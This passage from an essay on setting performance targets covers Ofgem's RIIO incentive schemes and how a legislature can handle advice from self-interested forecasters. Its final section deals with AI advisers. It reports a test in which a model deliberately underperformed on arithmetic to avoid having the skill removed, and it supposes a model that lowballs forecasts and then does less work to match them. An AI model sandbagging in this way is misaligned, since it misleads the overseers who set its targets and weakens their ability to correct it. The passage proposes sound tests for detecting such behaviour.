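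Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) gives the main reason for dropping the menu. It works only if the regulator's estimate is independent of the company's, and Ofgem's was not, because it relied partly on what companies submitted. In the table's example, if forecasting £120 million instead of £110 million raised Ofgem's estimate by just £1 million, the company would be nearly £0.4 million better off. Ofgem also found the menu complex and often misunderstood.

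Ofgem replaced the menu with a rule based on how much it could check. Companies kept 50% of savings on costs that Ofgem could estimate confidently from independent evidence and 15% of savings on other costs, with the two rates blended into one for each company. A separate incentive rewarded or penalised companies for their business plans. In the first round, National Grid's electricity transmission business lost £64.1 million, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024).

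That decision also describes a ratchet. In the previous round, a company that forecast less than Ofgem's model predicted got an allowance equal to its own low forecast. An honest low forecast therefore cost the company money, and the incentive had to make up for that. The current controls run from April 2026 to March 2031, according to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025). Under these controls, Ofgem offers its largest rewards where it can compare companies, and the company with the lowest costs for similar work gets the most.

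The consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that six of the eight companies earned a reward and that Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending they had requested. It had allowed 84% in the previous round. Ofgem can reject spending because it is unnecessary as well as because it is overpriced, so these figures don't measure exaggeration. But they give little sign that companies now ask for much less than before, and some companies have asked for the old menu back.

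Ofgem's experience also shows the drawback of promising not to revise a target. When gas companies gained more freedom over replacing old iron pipes, Ofgem still based their allowances on the earlier, more expensive approach, and included no way to revisit them. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018), which Ofgem commissioned, criticizes this, as well as a target for power cuts that relied on outdated data and that several companies were beating. A legislature that fixes the employment service's provisional target for five years will avoid the ratchet, but it may pay for results that have become easy to achieve for four of those years.

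### Procedures for handling interested advice

The most useful lesson from Ofgem is to get an independent estimate before reading the optimizer's. Chile does this when it plans government spending around the long-run price of copper. A finance minister would like to overestimate that price, so the government asks outside experts for forecasts, drops the highest and lowest, and averages the rest. An employment service's legislature could ask a few labour economists and managers from other regions what placement rate a well-run service would achieve with the same clients. They should write down their figures before they see the service's, because even an expert who distrusts a number tends to adjust their own estimate towards it.

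The service should then publish its own submission, with the data and assumptions behind it. If managers say 1,500 clients can't work, doctors and client groups can dispute that claim, and other services can say how they treat similar people. Publication also makes it awkward for the service to tell the legislature that 54% is the limit while telling a funding body that 60% is within reach. The service may have to withhold some material to protect clients' privacy, but the independent experts can still read it.

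A named manager should sign the forecast. Ofgem has asked directors to confirm that forecasts are their best estimates, and it judged that auditors are good at checking past figures but much less effective at holding managers to account for predictions. The legislature can record how each forecast turned out, but it should be careful about correcting for past errors automatically. If it adds 4 points to every forecast because the service beat the last one by 4, it creates another ratchet, since doing better than forecast raises the next forecast.

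When an institution changes its measure, somebody should keep reporting the old one. The federal studies could detect lower pass marks only because NAEP stayed the same while the state tests changed. For the employment service, the measurement body could use its existing survey to publish the placement rate under both definitions for, say, five years. The old rate should carry no reward or penalty. If it falls, somebody should ask why, since there may be a good reason, such as staff moving from quick placements to lasting ones.

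The legislature should also demand more evidence when a proposal benefits the people who make it. Suppose that excluding a group of clients is justified in 30% of cases, and that half of all managers would propose it only when it was justified, while the other half would propose it regardless. A proposal then raises the chance that the exclusion is justified from 30% to 46%. If nine managers in ten would propose it regardless, the chance rises only to 32%. A proposal that would lower the service's own score is much more convincing, because few managers would make it without good cause. Courts similarly give extra weight to statements that damage the person who made them.

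The service could re-run last year's cases under its proposed definition. If its score rose by more than a point, an outside body would have to confirm the figures and the reasons before the legislature could vote. If the score fell or stayed the same, the ordinary procedure would apply.

As with the British retail price index, a rule that treats the two directions differently can make the measure drift. Here the measure would get steadily stricter, even when clients really were getting harder to place. So the extra burden should depend on who makes the proposal. The ordinary standard should apply if the independent experts or a panel of clients propose the same exclusion, because they gain nothing from a higher placement rate.

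### When the adviser is an AI system

Unlike Weitzman's contract, these procedures don't depend on what the adviser wants, so they all work just as well when software writes the forecast. A bonus doesn't motivate a language model, but it can still influence the managers who decide what to ask the model and which of its answers to pass on. The independent experts should therefore question the model themselves and keep a record of the instructions and every answer.

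A developer could instead build the contract into training by penalising a model for each point of error in its forecasts. This is a standard way to train forecasting software, but it is unsafe if the model also allocates caseworkers' time, because it could forecast 54% and then make the forecast come true by doing less. To prevent this, the developer would have to add the formula's reward for results, which over several years would bring back the ratchet. Using one system to forecast and another to allocate is simpler. Neither approach guarantees honest forecasts, since training may produce a system that pursues something other than its reward.

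Some evidence suggests that a model can hold back for the same reason as a factory worker. In a multiplication test that Apollo Research reported in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally got 99% of the answers right, but it got 34% after reading that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. That model is long out of date and the situation was artificial, so the result shows only that a system can behave this way.

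An AI adviser has a great advantage over a human one because the legislature can ask it the same question hundreds of times under different conditions. In half the runs, the instructions could say that the forecast will become the target by which the service judges the system. In the other half, they could say that the forecast is for a research paper and will affect nothing, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the average answer is 55% when the system is told it has a stake and 58% when it is told it has none. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 4 points, 100 runs of each kind would be ample to rule out chance. A third version could say that the system benefits from a high target, to see whether its answers rise.

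The test resembles the experiment in which Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader wanted, but the test needs no retraining. It can miss a bias if the model recognises the test and answers consistently, or if the model has learned to give low forecasts in every situation. In the second case, the two averages would match and both would be wrong.

Checking forecasts against known results can catch the second fault. The experts could give the system old data from 40 other employment services and ask it to predict results that were not in its training data. If its predictions are accurate for other services but consistently low for its own service, the legislature should disregard its advice on the target. Even an accurate forecast of what a service will achieve may understate what it could achieve, because all 40 services may be performing below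 their capacity.

To find out whether the software itself is holding back, the legislature could randomly choose a few job centres, promise that their results will never affect the target, and include that promise in the information the software there receives. If placements rise to 58% in the exempt centres and stay at 54% in the others, the ratchet is probably lowering the placement rate by about 4 percentage points. Staff would respond to the promise too, so the trial could not separate their caution from the software's unless some centres informed only the staff or only the software. The trial would be worth running only if the legislature kept its promise, because breaking it once would spoil every later trial.
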